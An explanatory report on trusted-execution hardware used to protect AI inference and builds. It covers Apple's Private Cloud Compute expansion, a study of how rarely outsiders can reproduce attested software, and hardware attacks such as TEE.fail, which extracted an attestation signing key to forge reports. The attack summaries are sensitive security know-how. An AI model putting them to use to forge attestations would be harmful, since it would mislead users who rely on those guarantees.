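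In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that all binaries for these servers will be public too and that devices will accept only software that Apple has approved. NVIDIA confirmed that the service uses its Blackwell GPUs in their confidential-computing mode. According to InfoQ (2026), the rollout was still a preview in July, and Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year. Until it does, outsiders will know much less about these servers than about the original ones.

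### Whether outsiders can rebuild the measured software

A measurement is a hash, so it identifies a program without revealing anything about it. If outsiders have neither the program nor a way to reproduce it from source, attestation proves only that the server is running a program they haven't been able to examine.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, investigated how common this problem is. They collected 115 deployments of trusted execution environments from a public list of open-source projects and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. Then they tried to reproduce each one's measurement:

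| Stage | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Collected | 115 |
| Source code and a reference measurement or binary available | 27 |
| Compiled successfully | 25 |
| Measurement reproduced from public information | 7 |
| Measurement reproduced with the developers' help | 3 more |

About 91 per cent were therefore not reproducible. The successes included the service with which the messaging app Signal finds a user's contacts.

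Some of the failures had small causes. To reproduce Microsoft's CCF, a framework for shared databases, the researchers needed the name of the directory where the official build had run. The instructions for Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs in a protected environment, recommended Ubuntu 22.04, but its developers had used Debian 11 for the release. A protected version of the web server NGINX creates a new certificate during every build, which changes its measurement, so no outsider can match it. For 11 of the 17 that never matched, the developers didn't reply and the cause remains unknown.

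Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers. Ten said they gave reproducibility no priority or hadn't considered it. Another said the whole system's security depends on it.

The 91 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly to AI services. About a quarter of the deployments were academic prototypes, most used an older Intel technology that protects single programs, and none of the 27 that the researchers could test was an inference engine. The results on build tools are more useful for planning an AI service. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used tools designed for repeatable builds, such as Nix, were reproducible, compared with only three of the 57 with no stated build system.

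### Attacks on trusted hardware

The main objection to all these hardware-based systems is that researchers keep breaking the hardware. Four attacks from recent years all affect the integrity of protected machines, which both attestable builds and attested engines depend on:

| Attack | Published | What the attacker needed | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024, conference paper in 2025 | Usually brief access to a memory module, and equipment for about $10 | AMD released firmware updates |
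| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | A $50 device between the processor and its DDR4 memory | Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as outside their products' protection |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | A device for under $1,000 on newer DDR5 memory, and administrator rights | Intel and AMD gave the same response |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Administrator rights on an AMD server, but no physical access | AMD released processor updates |

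BadRAM makes a memory module report a false size, so two addresses point to the same memory location and an attacker can alter protected data. AMD's update checks for this at startup. Battering RAM gets around such a check by behaving normally during startup and redirecting addresses afterward.

TEE.fail is the most damaging for remote attestation. The encryption in these processors always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. The researchers recorded the traffic between processor and memory and recovered from it an Intel machine's secret key for signing attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for any software, from any computer. The researchers also showed that an operator could use forged reports to make an unprotected GPU workload look protected.

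Arko and Asad exclude devices on the memory bus from the attacks that Kettle resists, and describe the excluded attacker as someone with physical possession of the running machine. After TEE.fail, the exclusion also covers an attacker who never reaches the real build server. She can buy a server of the same type, extract its key, and sign a false build record for a malicious vLLM wheel. A user who accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor would accept the false record.

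Hugenroth and colleagues offer a partial answer. Reports include the firmware version, so users can reject files from machines that lack a fix. If a type of hardware fails completely, publishers can revoke everything built on it and compile it again elsewhere. Checking the firmware version works for BadRAM and StackWarp, which have fixes, but helps less against a device on the memory bus, because the report from such a machine can look the same as any other. Revoking a stolen key also requires someone to learn of the theft.

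Hugenroth and colleagues also argue that attestable builds are less exposed than other uses of the technology because they need only integrity, not secrecy. An attack that only leaks data can't change a compiled file, and the source code is often public. Users of an inference service want to keep their prompts secret, so side-channel attacks, which infer data from timing or other traces of a computation, also matter there. Their paper cites several such attacks on AMD and Intel hardware, including one from 2025 that used AMD's performance counters.

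Unlike Kettle, Apple plans for physical attackers. Its original servers are inspected at the factory and again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also publishes auditors' reports on how it prepares and checks the servers, most recently for the period to April 2026. An attacker who breaks into one server can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to it, because the equipment that assigns servers can't identify who sent a request.

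Apple keeps a log of every server in its fleet in Google's data centres. If devices or Apple's systems check each attestation report against that log, a key stolen from a server outside the fleet should be useless. For components that could leak user data, Apple also requires evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent makers, so a stolen Intel key alone shouldn't be enough. These measures were still being phased in during the summer preview. Outsiders also can't confirm from an attestation report that a particular server has never been opened.
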